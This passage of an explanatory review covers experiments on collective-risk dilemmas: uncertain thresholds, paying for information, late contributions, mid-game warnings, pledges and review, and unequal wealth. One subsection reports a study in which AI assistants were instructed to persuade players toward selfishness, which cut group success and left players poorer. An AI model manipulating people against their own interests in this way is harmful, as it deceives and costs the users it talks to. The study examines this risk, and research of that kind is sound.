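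| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that paid at least €120 |
|---|---|
| It was €120 | 10 of 10 |
| The probabilities, with €120 most likely | 2 of 10 |
| The probabilities, with all values equally likely | 2 of 10 |
| Roughly how the probabilities were spread, before 12 unknown additions | 1 of 10 |
| Only that another student had chosen the probabilities | 0 of 10 |

A total of €120 is a fair test of success in only some rows. When all threshold values were equally likely, a group did best on average by stopping at €100, which gave each player an expected €12.00, compared with €11.70 at €120 and about €11.90 at €80. Groups that stopped a little early therefore lost almost nothing. When €120 was the most likely threshold, it was also the best target, but eight of the ten groups fell short of it.

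In both treatments with known probabilities, the best total for the group was also an equilibrium, so a prisoner's dilemma cannot explain these failures. The possible thresholds were €20 apart, so players could aim for a particular one. But several other equilibria had similar payoffs, and a player who paid a little less had less to lose than with a known threshold. Uncertainty can thus make it harder for players to coordinate even when a good equilibrium exists.

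Ambiguity also made groups less predictable. When players knew only that another student had chosen the probabilities, total payments ranged from €26, in a group that paid €6 in the first round, to €118, in a group that paid €14. In both ambiguous treatments, groups that paid more in the first round also paid more in later rounds, with correlations of about 0.7 and 0.8. When players knew the threshold, groups that paid little at first caught up later.

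Groups whose members paid unequal amounts also tended to raise less under ambiguity. Each of these correlations rests on only ten groups, and they do not prove that an early or equal start causes success. But the players' explanations support the idea. Across the whole experiment, 31% said they had reduced their payments after seeing others pay little.

### Paying to find out

People might overcome uncertainty by paying to learn where the threshold lies. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Xu and Stangenberg in which players could buy exact, private information about an uncertain threshold. Groups succeeded more often when players had this option, and more often still when players could see who had bought the information.

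Fernández Domingos and colleagues study the same choice in an evolutionary model. Members of a population of 100 meet in groups of eight and tend to copy those who earn more. Contributing costs a tenth of a member's money. The threshold is the required number of contributors, drawn anew for each game and ranging from zero to eight.

If all nine thresholds are equally likely, one member's contribution has a one-in-nine chance of being decisive, however many others contribute. Contributing is then worthwhile only if the risk is above 90%. With a known threshold of four, the chance of being decisive is at most 29% by Santos and Pacheco's formula, so contributing can be worthwhile at any risk above about 34%. Barrett's argument thus also applies to a game where people contribute either a fixed amount or nothing.

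Knowing the threshold is never worth more to an individual than the cost of contributing. For someone who would otherwise contribute, it saves at most one wasted contribution. Someone who would otherwise hold back may learn that their contribution is likely to be decisive, but if that chance were worth more than the cost of contributing, they would already do better by contributing without the information.

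When information cost a tenth as much as contributing, 30% to 50% of the population bought it, and groups succeeded more often at almost every level of risk. When it cost as much as contributing, few people bought it and groups did worse than without the option. Individuals gained little even when information was cheap, because buyers followed crude rules. Some contributed only if the threshold was at least four and others only if it was lower, whether or not their own contribution was likely to matter.

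Information helps more if buyers share it, because one informed member can then guide the whole group, and cooperation emerges at a lower risk. But each member would rather someone else paid for the information, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Buyers earn less than those who rely on them if the risk is too low for cooperation to emerge. At higher risks they earn more, because people who wait for others to buy information sometimes end up in a group where nobody has bought any.

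Sharing also lets false information spread. In another version of the model, people pass what they hear to their neighbours in a network and believe the first message that reaches them. Random errors in these messages did little harm, since some made the threshold seem too high and others too low. False claims that no contributions were needed did much more harm, because people who relied on them stopped contributing.

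In a network where everyone had seven neighbours, five sources of this false claim reduced the success rate by 14 to 16 percentage points. In a network with a few highly connected members, five sources in those positions reduced the success rate from 27% to 2% when high thresholds were the most likely. In the largest attack, 20 sources in the evenly connected network reduced success from 81% to 12%. Much of that fall occurred because the sources never contributed, since 20 non-contributors who sent no message reduced success to 41%. Success recovered once the researchers removed the sources, but recovery from the largest attack took thousands of generations.

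People who buy information limit the damage from false claims because they know the true threshold and pass it on. False claims reached 35% of the population when fewer than 5% were buyers, but only 6% when more than 15% were. Passing messages on also weakens this protection, because fewer people buy information they can get from their neighbours.

The protection depends on the assumption that anyone who pays always learns the exact threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that real warnings of a tipping point can be absent, false or too late, so people who pay for research may still disagree about how much effort is enough.

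## Late contributions, milestones and warnings midway

A group in the ten-round game can recover from a slow start. Six players paying the maximum of €4 each raise €24 a round, so a group that has paid nothing by the end of round 5 can still reach €120 if everyone pays the maximum in every remaining round. If the group also pays nothing in round 6, it can raise at most €96 and is certain to fail.

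A euro counts the same towards the threshold whether it is paid early or late, and a player's winnings depend only on the total they pay. Players still tend to put off paying. In the 2008 experiment, groups facing a 90% risk left a disproportionate share of their payments to the second half of the game. The timing matters because players learn something from each payment that others make or withhold, and it changes what they can still do.

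### Why players wait

One reason to wait is to see whether the others will pay, since money paid into a group that fails is wasted. For players who care only about their average winnings, this reason weakens as the risk rises. At p = 0.9, players who pay €20 into a failing group give up only €2 in expected winnings, because they would probably have lost the money anyway. At p = 0.6, they give up €8.

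Waiting can also make other players pay. A player who has paid nothing by halfway can pay at most €20 in the remaining five rounds, which is the fair share, so the others can't expect that player to make up for what they don't pay. A player who pays €4 in each of the first five rounds has already paid the fair share but still has €20 and five rounds in which to spend it, so the others may hold back in the hope that this player will make up the shortfall.

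Abou Chakra and Traulsen found that this second kind of reasoning prevails in computer simulations. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, simulated players start with random strategies. For each round, a strategy sets a cut-off for the pot, one payment to make if the pot has reached it, and another to make if it has not. Strategies that earn more then spread.

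When the risk was high, the pattern that came to dominate was to contribute nothing in the first half and the maximum in every round of the second. Abou Chakra and Traulsen call it "fair rational", because the player contributes a fair share, but as late as possible. They also started populations in which everyone followed the same pattern and measured how long it lasted. At high risk, the late fair share lasted longer than every other pattern they tried, including equal contributions in every round, a fair share given entirely in the first half, and no contributions.

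Players waited longer when the limit on payments per round was higher. With a limit equivalent to €2, they had to pay in every round to reach the threshold, and they did, while with a limit of €10 they waited until round 9. Abou Chakra and Traulsen warn that people who overestimate how fast they can act later will be too optimistic about catching up.

They regard the late strategy's lack of slack as a strength, because everyone must then pay or face the loss. Among real players it is also a danger, because if all six wait until round 6, a single payment of €2 instead of €4 makes the group fail, whether the player was greedy or careless.

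In the simulations, players moved most of their payments to the first half of the game when money in the pot earned enough interest for a small early payment to replace a larger late one. The groups also became less stable, because strategies that exploited early payers could spread.

### Why early payments still matter

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that early rounds help people build trust, which would make them useful even if successful players pay late. Two parties who each fear being cheated may refuse to hand over a large sum, but if they divide it into small instalments, each can test the other's good faith while risking little.

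Hilbe and colleagues examined this idea by adding a second round to their two-player game. The pair still needs €40, but each player can now pay €0 or €20 in each round and can base the second decision on what the partner did in the first. Some players pay only if the partner has already paid. Others pay only if the partner has not, hoping that a partner who has paid once will be generous enough to pay again and cover the whole cost.

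The researchers drew 20,000 random starting populations and let the more profitable strategies spread. At 80% risk, more than 95% of the populations learned to reach the threshold when the game had two rounds, compared with 63% when it had one. Across all levels of risk, the lowest average payoff was more than 17% higher with two rounds than with one.

Early payments helped because they brought in players who would pay only after seeing someone else do so. Once most of the population was cooperating, players gained by paying later, since a late payer is harder to exploit. When the risk of disaster was between one half and about two thirds, early payers remained the majority. Above that, payments shifted to the second round, and as disaster approached certainty, players were twice as likely to pay in the second round as in the first. Early payments may therefore start cooperation and largely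 disappear once it is established.

More rounds also helped larger groups in the simulations, though some groups still failed with 12 rounds and near-certain disaster if they fell short. The chance to observe others and respond mattered, rather than the length of the game in hours or days. Players in a single simultaneous vote don't have this chance, however long they have to think.

Hilbe and colleagues suggest several reasons why the simulated players delayed more than the real ones did in 2008. Simulated players saw only the total in the pot, while real players could see who had paid. Real players also played only once, so they could not learn that waiting is advantageous, and many probably thought it fair to pay a little each round. If inexperience was one of the reasons, people who had played such games before would wait longer, which would make their groups more vulnerable to a late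 mistake.

### When nobody knows which round is the last

Waiting until the second half is safe only if players know when the game will end. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) took this knowledge away in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*. Their players, university students in Brussels, played the standard game at 90% risk with no mention of the climate.

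In the control treatment, the 12 groups knew that the game had ten rounds. In a second treatment, with 14 groups, the game had a one-in-three chance of stopping after round 8 and after each later round, based on the roll of a virtual die. In a third, with 15 groups, the chance was one in five from round 6 onwards. The average length was ten rounds in every treatment, and the researchers checked that players understood this.

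The average length of a game is a poor guide to when a group should finish. A game that can end as early as round 6 has only a 41% chance of lasting until round 10, and one that can end as early as round 8 has a 44% chance. A group that contributes a steady 12 units a round will therefore fall short of 120 units more often than not. To be certain of reaching 120, it must contribute 20 units a round if the game can end at round 6, or 15 if it can end at round 8, out of a possible 24.

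The more uncertain the end of the game was, the more players paid in the first five rounds, but this did not make their groups more successful. Eight of the 12 control groups reached the threshold, and groups with slight uncertainty did about as well. Groups that could run out of time after round 6 did worse.

A group loses nothing by paying early, because the threshold is the same whenever it pays. But an individual player takes a risk by paying 20 units before knowing whether the others will do the same. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that players were willing to make some of their payments earlier but hesitated to pay most of their share at the start without assurance that the others would pay too.

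Uncertainty also made payments less equal. Even in successful groups, fewer players paid exactly half their money and more paid well above or below it. Some players may have planned for the game to end early while others gambled that it would end late. The gamblers would then have free-ridden whenever the others paid enough to save the group.

When players knew when the game would end, a player's payment had no clear relation to what the rest of the group had paid in the previous round. When the end was uncertain, members of successful groups paid more after the others had paid more, and less after the others had paid less. This pattern was weak or absent in failed groups.

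Fernández Domingos and colleagues take this as evidence that reciprocity helps groups succeed, and their evolutionary model supports that interpretation. In the model, reciprocal players become the most common type of contributor when the end of the game is uncertain, while players who pay 2 units every round survive only when it is known. The experimental evidence is less conclusive because members of a successful group tend to pay heavily at the same time and all stop once they reach the target, which would make them look responsive even if they were not.

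A later model, in *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues, 2018), supports early action more strongly. The usual game has a single disaster at a known time. In the model, both the timing and the size of the losses were uncertain, and players did best by contributing at once. This result identifies the best strategy, but the Brussels groups show that players may adjust in the right direction and still not adjust enough.

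### A milestone halfway

An intermediate target is another way to discourage waiting. If the group must have a certain amount in the pot halfway through the game, players cannot put off every payment until the second half.

Manfred Milinski, Torsten Röhl and Jochem Marotzke tested this in 2011 with groups of six playing ten rounds towards a known final threshold. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, payments were fairly steady without a milestone, but with one they peaked in the middle of the game, dropped sharply, and rose again towards the end. Groups with a milestone were also modestly more likely to reach the final threshold.

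We would expect this pattern if players treated the milestone as a second deadline and waited for that one too. For example, a group that needs €60 by the end of round 5 can pay nothing in the first two rounds and still succeed by paying €24 a round after that. The milestone limits how far behind the group can fall, but players still have a reason to wait.

A milestone may still help because it leaves the group with less to raise in the last rounds, when mistakes are hardest to repair. Reaching it also shows that enough members are willing to pay, which is the assurance that early payments gave in the model by Hilbe and colleagues. But missing it could persuade players that the group will fail. The modest gain in the 2011 experiment suggests that the benefits outweighed this danger, at least when everyone knew both targets from the start.

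### A warning that narrows the range

Groups can also receive news during the game. The range of possible thresholds may shrink as a danger approaches, and a group that held back under wide uncertainty might then start to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range, but their players knew it from the beginning and chose only once. Hurlstone and colleagues asked whether a group that had settled into one pattern of payments could move to another.

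The participants were 240 staff and students at the University of Western Australia, in 40 groups of six. They played the ten-round game, with a certain 90% loss for groups that missed the threshold. Before rounds 1 and 6, each player proposed a group target and said how much they would pay. Neither was binding.

Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other 30 knew only that it could be any whole number of dollars from $0 to $240, each equally likely. Before round 6, ten of these groups learned unexpectedly that it now lay between $84 and $156, within 30% of $120. Another ten learned that it lay between $108 and $132, within 10%. The computer drew the actual threshold after the last round.

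| What players knew | Average total | Groups that paid at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold was $120 | $119.00 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| It lay between $0 and $240 | $101.40 | 3 of 10 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109.40 | 4 of 10 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124.20 | 7 of 10 | 61% |

The wide warning had little effect. It kept payments from declining as they did in groups without a warning, but the total rose only slightly, and the rise could easily have been chance. Although these groups paid more, their average chance of avoiding the loss was slightly lower than without a warning, because the warning ruled out the very low thresholds in the original range that could have saved groups that had paid little.

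After the narrow warning, payments jumped in round 6 and then declined gradually. These groups paid significantly more in the second half than groups without a warning. They also succeeded more often, seven out of ten against three, but with so few groups the difference could have arisen by chance (p = 0.18). The same is true of the rise from 42% to 61%. Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably.

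Precision mattered because it changed the return on contributing. Suppose a group has raised $120 in equal shares, so each player has $20 left, and the group has an even chance of success. A dollar that a player keeps is then worth 55 cents on average. Contributing it raises the chance of success by 1/240 without a warning, 1/72 after the wide warning and 1/24 after the narrow one. Success is worth $18 more to that player than failure, so the contributed dollar returns about 8, 25 or 75 cents. The return exceeds 55 cents only after the narrow warning, which is consistent with the dividing line that Barrett and Dannenberg found.

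Even the groups with the narrow warning stopped contributing too soon. Only two of the ten raised at least $132, or $22 per player, the amount that guaranteed each player would keep $18. A group that raised $120 could expect to keep $11 per player.

Self-interest can explain part of this. As a group becomes safer, a dollar kept is worth more, and Hurlstone and colleagues' model predicts that self-interested players would stop at about $125, very close to the actual average. But the groups had also proposed targets of around $120, and a proposal costs nothing. Players who understood that $132 was best for everyone could have proposed it even if they meant to pay less themselves. Many seem to have taken the middle of the range as the target, which still left a 50% chance of disaster.

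### A warning that the target is higher

The Australian groups received news about a threshold whose average value had not changed. Real warnings may also reveal that a danger is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this kind of warning in a 2026 manuscript, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. They recruited 750 people online and split them into 150 groups of five, with 25 groups in each of six treatments. Each player had 40 tokens worth £0.50 each, and the other rules were the same as in the Australian experiment.

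In four treatments, players received no warning. They knew from the start that the threshold was 100, that it was 150, or that it lay within 50 tokens of one of these values. In the other two, players began with a range of 50 to 150 and learned before round 6 that the threshold lay between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that paid at least 100 | Groups that paid at least 150 |
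|---|---|---|
| It was 100 | 100% | Not needed |
| It lay between 50 and 150 | 80% | Not needed on average |
| It was 150 | Nearly all | 64% |
| It lay between 100 and 200 | Nearly all | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 96% | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 100% | 36% |

The 96% corrects the manuscript's figure of 90%, which is impossible with 25 groups because each group counts for 4%. The significance test reported beside the 90% fits 24 successes out of 25. In the treatments with a threshold range, reaching 150 is only a benchmark, since a group that pays exactly 150 still has about an even chance of falling below the real threshold.

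Groups that received either warning paid well above what groups paid if they still believed the threshold was between 50 and 150. If the first estimate had been right and the threshold was 100, the warned groups would have been at least as safe as the others, and probably safer. The warnings did much less to help groups reach the new target of 150. Groups warned halfway reached it about as often as groups that had faced the range of 100 to 200 from the start.

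A more surprising result is that nine of the 25 groups that knew from the beginning that they needed 150 tokens failed to raise them. Every group succeeded when the known threshold was 100. The researchers say that, to their knowledge, this is the first experimental evidence that knowing the threshold for certain may not be enough for a group to reach it when its members have to give up more to do so.

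A higher threshold leaves less to gain from success and less room for free-riders. With equal shares, each player keeps 20 tokens at a threshold of 100 but only 10 at a threshold of 150, compared with 4 if nobody contributes. A self-interested player would contribute at most 36 tokens to save the group. Three such players could raise 108, so a group can reach a threshold of 100 even if the other two contribute nothing. Four could raise only 144, so at a threshold of 150 a single player who refuses to contribute can leave the others with no reason to contribute either.

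A threshold of 150 tokens also leaves less time for delay. Five players can contribute at most 20 tokens a round. They can contribute nothing for five rounds and still reach 100, but after three rounds without contributions they can no longer reach 150.

### Too vague or too late

A warning can fail because it doesn't locate the threshold precisely enough to make contributing worthwhile, or because it comes too late for the group to act on it. The two experiments gave players different amounts of time to act, and the difference is easy to calculate.

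A group in Australia that was paying $12 a round, on course for the average threshold of $120, could double its payments at any time. Doubling after round 7 would still bring its total to $156, the top of the wide range, and doubling after round 9 would bring it to $132. A warning before round 6 therefore left plenty of time. The wide warning failed because it was too vague to make further payments worthwhile for the people making them. The groups that fell short after the narrow warning could all have been safe if their members had been willing to pay a little more.

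The online groups had much less time. A group on course for 100 tokens pays 10 a round and can raise this to 20. If it starts to do so after round r, the most it can reach is:

10r + 20(10 − r) = 200 − 10r

This equals 150 when r is 5, so the warning came at the last moment when such a group could still reach 150. To be certain of reaching 165, the group would have needed the warning after round 3. It had enough money, with 150 tokens left at halfway, but could pay in only 100 of them.

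Most groups were probably a little ahead of this schedule. Early payments in the warned groups were consistent with the model's prediction of about 60 tokens for players who maximise their joint winnings. A group with 60 tokens at halfway must raise 90 of the 100 tokens its members can still pay to reach 150. If one member keeps paying 2 tokens a round instead of 4, the group reaches 150 only if the other four pay the maximum every round.

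The groups did respond. Hurlstone and colleagues report that contributions in the second half came closest to what self-interested players would give after such a start, about 83 tokens with the less precise warning and 94 with the more precise one. Both figures are close to the maximum of 100, and a group can hardly be expected to do better after a late warning. Much of the failure to reach 150 therefore seems to have come from having too few rounds left.

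The success rates support this reading. Sixteen of 25 groups reached 150 when they knew the exact threshold from the start, nine when they learned it to within 5 tokens at halfway, and seven when they learned it to within 15. Greater precision at halfway added two successful groups, and exact knowledge from the start added another seven. The other nine groups that knew the exact threshold from the start failed even with ten rounds to use that knowledge, presumably because the threshold was so costly to reach.

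This division is rough, because the difference of two groups could easily be chance and the groups with exact knowledge from the start had both more time and slightly better information. Separating the two effects would require groups that know from round 1 that the threshold lies between 145 and 155. The closest evidence is from Barrett and Dannenberg's one-round game, where players who knew the threshold to within 5 chips contributed about as much as those who knew it exactly. If the same holds over ten rounds, the delay accounts for most of the seven lost groups.

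Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that a warning must locate the threshold to within about 10% to produce a robust response, as in their earlier experiment. Their new results support this less clearly than the old ones did. The less precise warning also raised payments significantly, and the success rates after the two warnings were too similar to tell apart. Precision clearly mattered when players had time to spare but made little difference when they had none.

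Outside the laboratory, a group that waits for a more precise estimate of the threshold will probably have less time to act on it. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that the best way to learn where a threshold lies is to get closer to it, and by then it may be too late to stop. In the online game, each round in which a group contributes at a pace that would total 100 tokens takes 10 tokens off the most it can still raise. A group that kept to that pace through round 6 before learning that the threshold was exactly 150 could raise no more than 140.

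## Proposals, pledges and other communication

Players in the 2008 experiment could not talk to one another, and Barrett blames this for most of the failures at 90% risk. Later experimenters let players send limited messages, usually a proposal for how much the group should pay in total and a pledge of how much the sender will pay. Neither is binding, and breaking a pledge carries no penalty, so players have no obvious reason to believe one another's pledges.

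Comparing experiments suggests that these messages help when players know the threshold. In the 2008, 2017 and Brussels experiments, players could not communicate, and 20 of 33 groups facing a 90% risk reached a known threshold of half their money. In three later experiments, players could make proposals, and a failed group was certain to lose 90% of what it had left. In those experiments, 44 of 45 groups reached a threshold of the same relative size. But the experiments also differed in other ways, so studies that varied communication within one experiment provide better evidence.

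### Pledges between richer and poorer players

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) tested pledges on 240 students in Magdeburg, in 40 groups of six. Each group had to raise €120 over ten rounds or face a 50% risk of losing everything. Payments were fixed for the first three rounds. In half the groups, every player had to pay €2 a round. In the other half, three players had to pay €4 a round and three paid nothing, so the poorer players had €28 left when free play began and the richer ones had €40. The researchers wanted this to resemble the wealth and past emissions that countries inherit. After the three fixed rounds, every group had raised €36 and needed another €84.

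Half the groups of each kind could make pledges. After round 3, all the players announced at the same time how much they would pay over the remaining seven rounds. The screen then showed what each player had paid and pledged in total, so everyone could see whether the group was on course for €120. After round 7, players made new pledges for the last three rounds.

| Groups that reached €120 | Without pledges | With pledges |
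|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal start | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Tavoni and colleagues call the effect of communication dramatic, but the experiment was small. Of the 20 groups with pledges, 13 succeeded, compared with 7 of the 20 without. If pledges had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 11% of the time.

In the unequal groups, the players disagreed about who should raise the remaining €84:

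| Payments over the last seven rounds | Each richer player keeps | Each poorer player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | €20 on average | €14 on average |
| Everyone pays €14 | €26 | €14 |
| Richer players pay €18, poorer players €10 | €22 | €18 |
| Richer players pay €20, poorer players €8 | €20 | €20 |

Only the richer players gain from success if everyone pays the same from round 4, and only the poorer players gain if the richer ones make up for the unequal start. Players tended to favour the idea of fairness that benefited them. After the game, 90% of the poorer players agreed that the richer ones should pay more, compared with 62% of the richer players.

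In successful groups, richer and poorer players each paid about €20 over the whole game. In failed groups, the richer players paid €12.83 on average and the poorer ones €18.17, including the €12 they had been forced to pay. The richer players therefore made up part of the difference, but the poorer players would not cover the rest.

Richer players in successful groups showed early on that they would make up the difference. In round 4 they paid an average of €3.17 out of a possible €4, while richer players in failed groups paid €2.06. These averages include groups without pledges, where players could signal only by paying. With pledges, richer players could make the offer before anyone had to pay.

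Pledges seem to have mattered most towards the end. Payments in round 4 were similar in all four treatments. Players in unequal groups without pledges made about a fifth fewer €4 payments in the last three rounds than in the previous three, while those in equal groups with pledges made 71% more. Players also largely kept their pledges. In the unequal groups, they pledged an average of €32.60 per group for the last three rounds and paid €31.80.

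Players who stayed close to their pledges were more likely to be in a successful group. But keeping pledges may not have caused the success, because players who can see that their group will fail have good reason to stop paying.

### Five yes-or-no questions

In a pledge, a player states how much they intend to contribute. Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, tested messages that don't state an amount. They had 351 students in Kunming, China, play a ten-round game with a 50% risk, in groups of 3, 7 or 11. Each player had 40 units, and the threshold rose with group size so that the fair share was always 20. Players saw how much the group had contributed but not who had contributed it.

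In about half the groups, players answered up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds:

- Will the group reach the target?
- Are you satisfied with how the group did in this round?
- Are you satisfied with how it has done so far?
- Would you like the group to pay more?
- Could the group lose everything if it misses the target?

The players then saw only which answer the majority had given to each question.

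| Group size | Success rate without questions | Success rate with questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Just over 50% | Over 90% |
| 7 | Over 30% | About 60% |
| 11 | About 10% | About 20% |

Each treatment had only eight groups of 11, so the difference in the last row amounts to about one group. However, the effect across all group sizes was statistically significant, and two repetitions, one with 126 people from northern China and the other with 112 people from 33 countries, gave nearly the same success rates.

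Most groups fell behind at first, with or without the questions. Without the questions, the groups that failed mostly gave up, and they ended further short of the target than most failed groups of simulated players who paid at random. Failed groups that had the questions kept trying and narrowly missed. A narrow miss costs players more than giving up early, so the questions may have left players in groups of 11 worse off on average, since most of those groups failed either way.

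Larger groups failed more often even though their members paid about as much on average as those in small groups. One likely reason is that the average payment varies more from group to group when groups are small. If people typically pay slightly less than their fair share, a group of three may succeed because it happens to include two generous players. In a group of 11, generous and selfish players are more likely to cancel out.

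Wang and colleagues think the messages worked by keeping willing players hopeful. Players who paid at least their fair share mostly answered that the group would succeed and that it should pay more, while free-riders seemed content with how things were. But Wang and colleagues classified players by what they paid, which the messages may have changed, so it is unclear who would have free-ridden without the messages. They also had no treatment in which players answered the questions without seeing the majority's answers, so thinking about the questions may explain part of the effect, though they doubt it.

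### Promising more than they pay

Players in both of these experiments knew the threshold. In their one-round games, Barrett and Dannenberg varied how precisely players knew the threshold. Groups of ten made proposals and pledges before buying chips.

| Possible thresholds | Average proposal for the group | Total pledged | Total bought | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
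| 150 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 158 | 151 | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 161 | 151 | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 163 | 154 | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 18% |

Pledges fell slightly short of proposals in every treatment, by 5 to 10 chips. Purchases fell much further short of pledges, but only when the range was too wide for self-interest to support cooperation. As the range widened, players proposed and pledged more but bought less.

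When players knew the threshold was 150, they treated pledges that fell short of it as a warning and bought more than they had promised. When they knew only that the threshold lay between 145 and 155, some responded to a shortfall by buying more and others by buying less. In the two widest ranges, a player's pledge was not significantly correlated with what that player bought.

Incentives explain the difference. Players who know the threshold have good reason to keep their word, because holding back a promised chip can bring on the loss. Inside the widest threshold range, a player who buys a €1 chip gets only 20 cents of value from it, and gets the same 20 cents for free when somebody else buys one. Each player therefore gains by encouraging the others to buy chips while buying few.

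The players' own explanations fit this account. When they knew the threshold, 82% said they had proposed whatever would earn the group the most. When the range of possible thresholds was widest, 22% gave this reason, while 31% said they wanted to encourage others to contribute and 39% a realistic target. About a third of the players facing that range pledged to buy all 20 of their chips, but only two of the 100 did.

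Players were most likely to feel strongly that others had betrayed their trust when the threshold range was 140 to 160, just past the level of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. With that range, 30% felt this way, compared with 10% when players knew the threshold and 16% with the widest range, where they probably expected less of one another.

Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. As long as players knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as much as they had pledged.

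### Public review of pledges

Players might keep more of their promises if others could judge them publicly. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, countries choose their own pledges and then review one another's progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested a simple version of this process on 195 students in groups of five.

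Each player could buy five chips at €0.10 and 15 at €1.00. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought 50 chips or fewer, each player lost €20. Above 50, the risk of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100 chips. Between 50 and 100, a €1.00 chip returned €0.45 to its buyer and €2.25 to the group, so the players were in a prisoner's dilemma.

Each player first proposed a group target, and the median proposal became the target. Players then made individual pledges and bought chips in two stages. In three of the four treatments, they also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and everyone saw each player's average grade. The grades had no effect on earnings. Depending on the treatment, players gave them before buying any chips, between the two stages, or after the second stage.

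Players who expected a review before or after the purchases proposed group targets about 13 chips higher than players who expected no review. Pledges rose too, but purchases barely changed when the review came before or between the two stages. With a review at the end, groups bought about 69 chips on average instead of 58, which reduced the average risk of disaster from 84% to 62%. This increase fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.112), but with about ten groups in each treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

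A review at the end can influence purchases only if players anticipate their grades. They had reason to, because they had played three practice rounds and could see what others rewarded. Before any purchases, players gave better grades to those who pledged more. Between the stages, only purchases affected the grades. At the end, among players who had bought the same amount, those who had pledged more received worse grades.

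Barrett and Dannenberg's analysis suggests that review worked mainly by raising targets, which raised pledges and expectations. Players bought about 0.8 more chips for every extra chip they expected each of the others to buy. But high expectations did not guarantee high purchases. The six groups that bought 50 chips or fewer had pledged about 75 on average. In these groups, an average of 1.7 members bought five chips or fewer in the first stage, compared with 0.1 in the groups that bought at least 75. Other players responded to these free-riders by buying less in the second stage, and the free-riders kept their gains even if they received a bad grade.

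### Messages from an AI

*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI assistant could persuade players to contribute more. The 1,283 participants, recruited online, played 307 games of five rounds, usually in groups of five. Each round was a separate attempt to prevent a fictional flood. Every player received ten tokens, worth 5 cents each, and the group had to contribute an average of six per player. If it fell short, there was an 80% risk that everyone would lose the tokens they had kept in that round. Players could not talk to one another.

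Players in the control treatment made a single choice each round. Players in the other treatments made an initial choice, received a message, and could then revise their choice. Some read a fixed text that encouraged high contributions. Others chatted for at least 30 seconds with an AI assistant instructed to either raise or lower their contributions. In half of the AI treatments, the assistant also adapted its arguments to the player's answers to a questionnaire about sharing money. It might appeal to duty with a cooperative player and to self-protection with a more individualistic one.

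| Message | Average contribution (tokens) | Rounds in which the group reached the threshold | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 75% | $0.68 |
| Fixed text for cooperation | 6.35 | 75% | $0.70 |
| AI for cooperation, general | 6.62 | 86% | $0.72 |
| AI for cooperation, personalised | 6.57 | 84% | $0.71 |
| AI for selfishness, general | 5.62 | 51% | $0.54 |
| AI for selfishness, personalised | 5.41 | 41% | $0.49 |

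The cooperative assistant raised contributions by about 0.3 tokens, enough for some groups to reach the threshold, but the effect faded after the first round. The selfish assistant had a larger effect, which lasted throughout the game. Its advice made players poorer, because they lost more from their groups' additional failures than they saved by contributing less.

Møller and colleagues conclude that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation. But the cooperative assistant typically suggested adding only one token, while the selfish one suggested keeping back two or three more. There was also less room for improvement than for harm, because players without an assistant already contributed slightly more than the fair share and succeeded in three rounds out of four. Every member of a group had an assistant with the same aim, so the results don't show how much damage an AI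 could do by persuading a single player.

Unlike a pledge, the cooperative assistant also could not assure players that others would contribute more. It could argue for contributing more, but its information covered what its own player had done and not what the others intended.

### When unenforced promises are enough

Pledges can work without enforcement if each player does best by keeping their own pledge when they expect the others to keep theirs. For this, players must know the threshold fairly precisely and face a loss large enough to make their own payment worthwhile. Pledges then help them agree on who pays what and correct a shortfall in time. If each player gains by paying less whatever the others do, pledges cannot remove that incentive, even when everyone agrees on the target. Barrett and Dannenberg note that researchers have found the same pattern in other games, where restricted,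 anonymous messages help people coordinate more reliably than they help them resist free-riding.

Even when players know the threshold, one player who breaks a pledge can still cause the group to fail. Pledges also work less well when success leaves players with little. Hurlstone and colleagues found this with the costlier known threshold in their online experiment, where players could also make proposals and pledges.

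Players in these experiments could exchange only numbers, grades or yes-or-no answers. They could not explain why they had broken a promise, bargain over who deserved an exception, or offer something in return for a larger contribution. Real negotiators can do all of this, which might help them settle a dispute like the one between richer and poorer players in Tavoni and colleagues' experiment. But it would not remove the incentive to free-ride unless they also agreed on enforceable rewards or penalties.

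## Unequal wealth and unequal exposure to loss

In most of the experiments so far, all players started with the same money and faced the same danger. Tavoni and colleagues showed how unequal wealth can create conflict between richer and poorer players. Players can also differ in the cost of contributing, if some must give up more than others to bring the group a euro closer to the threshold. And they can differ in exposure, if the disaster is more likely to hit some of them or would take more of their money.

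Suppose a player starts with an amount E and can expect to lose a fraction r of it if the group fails. If self-interested, the player would pay at most rE, which replaces the earlier limit of 40p. As before, the players' limits must add up to at least the threshold.

### Several fair ways to share the cost

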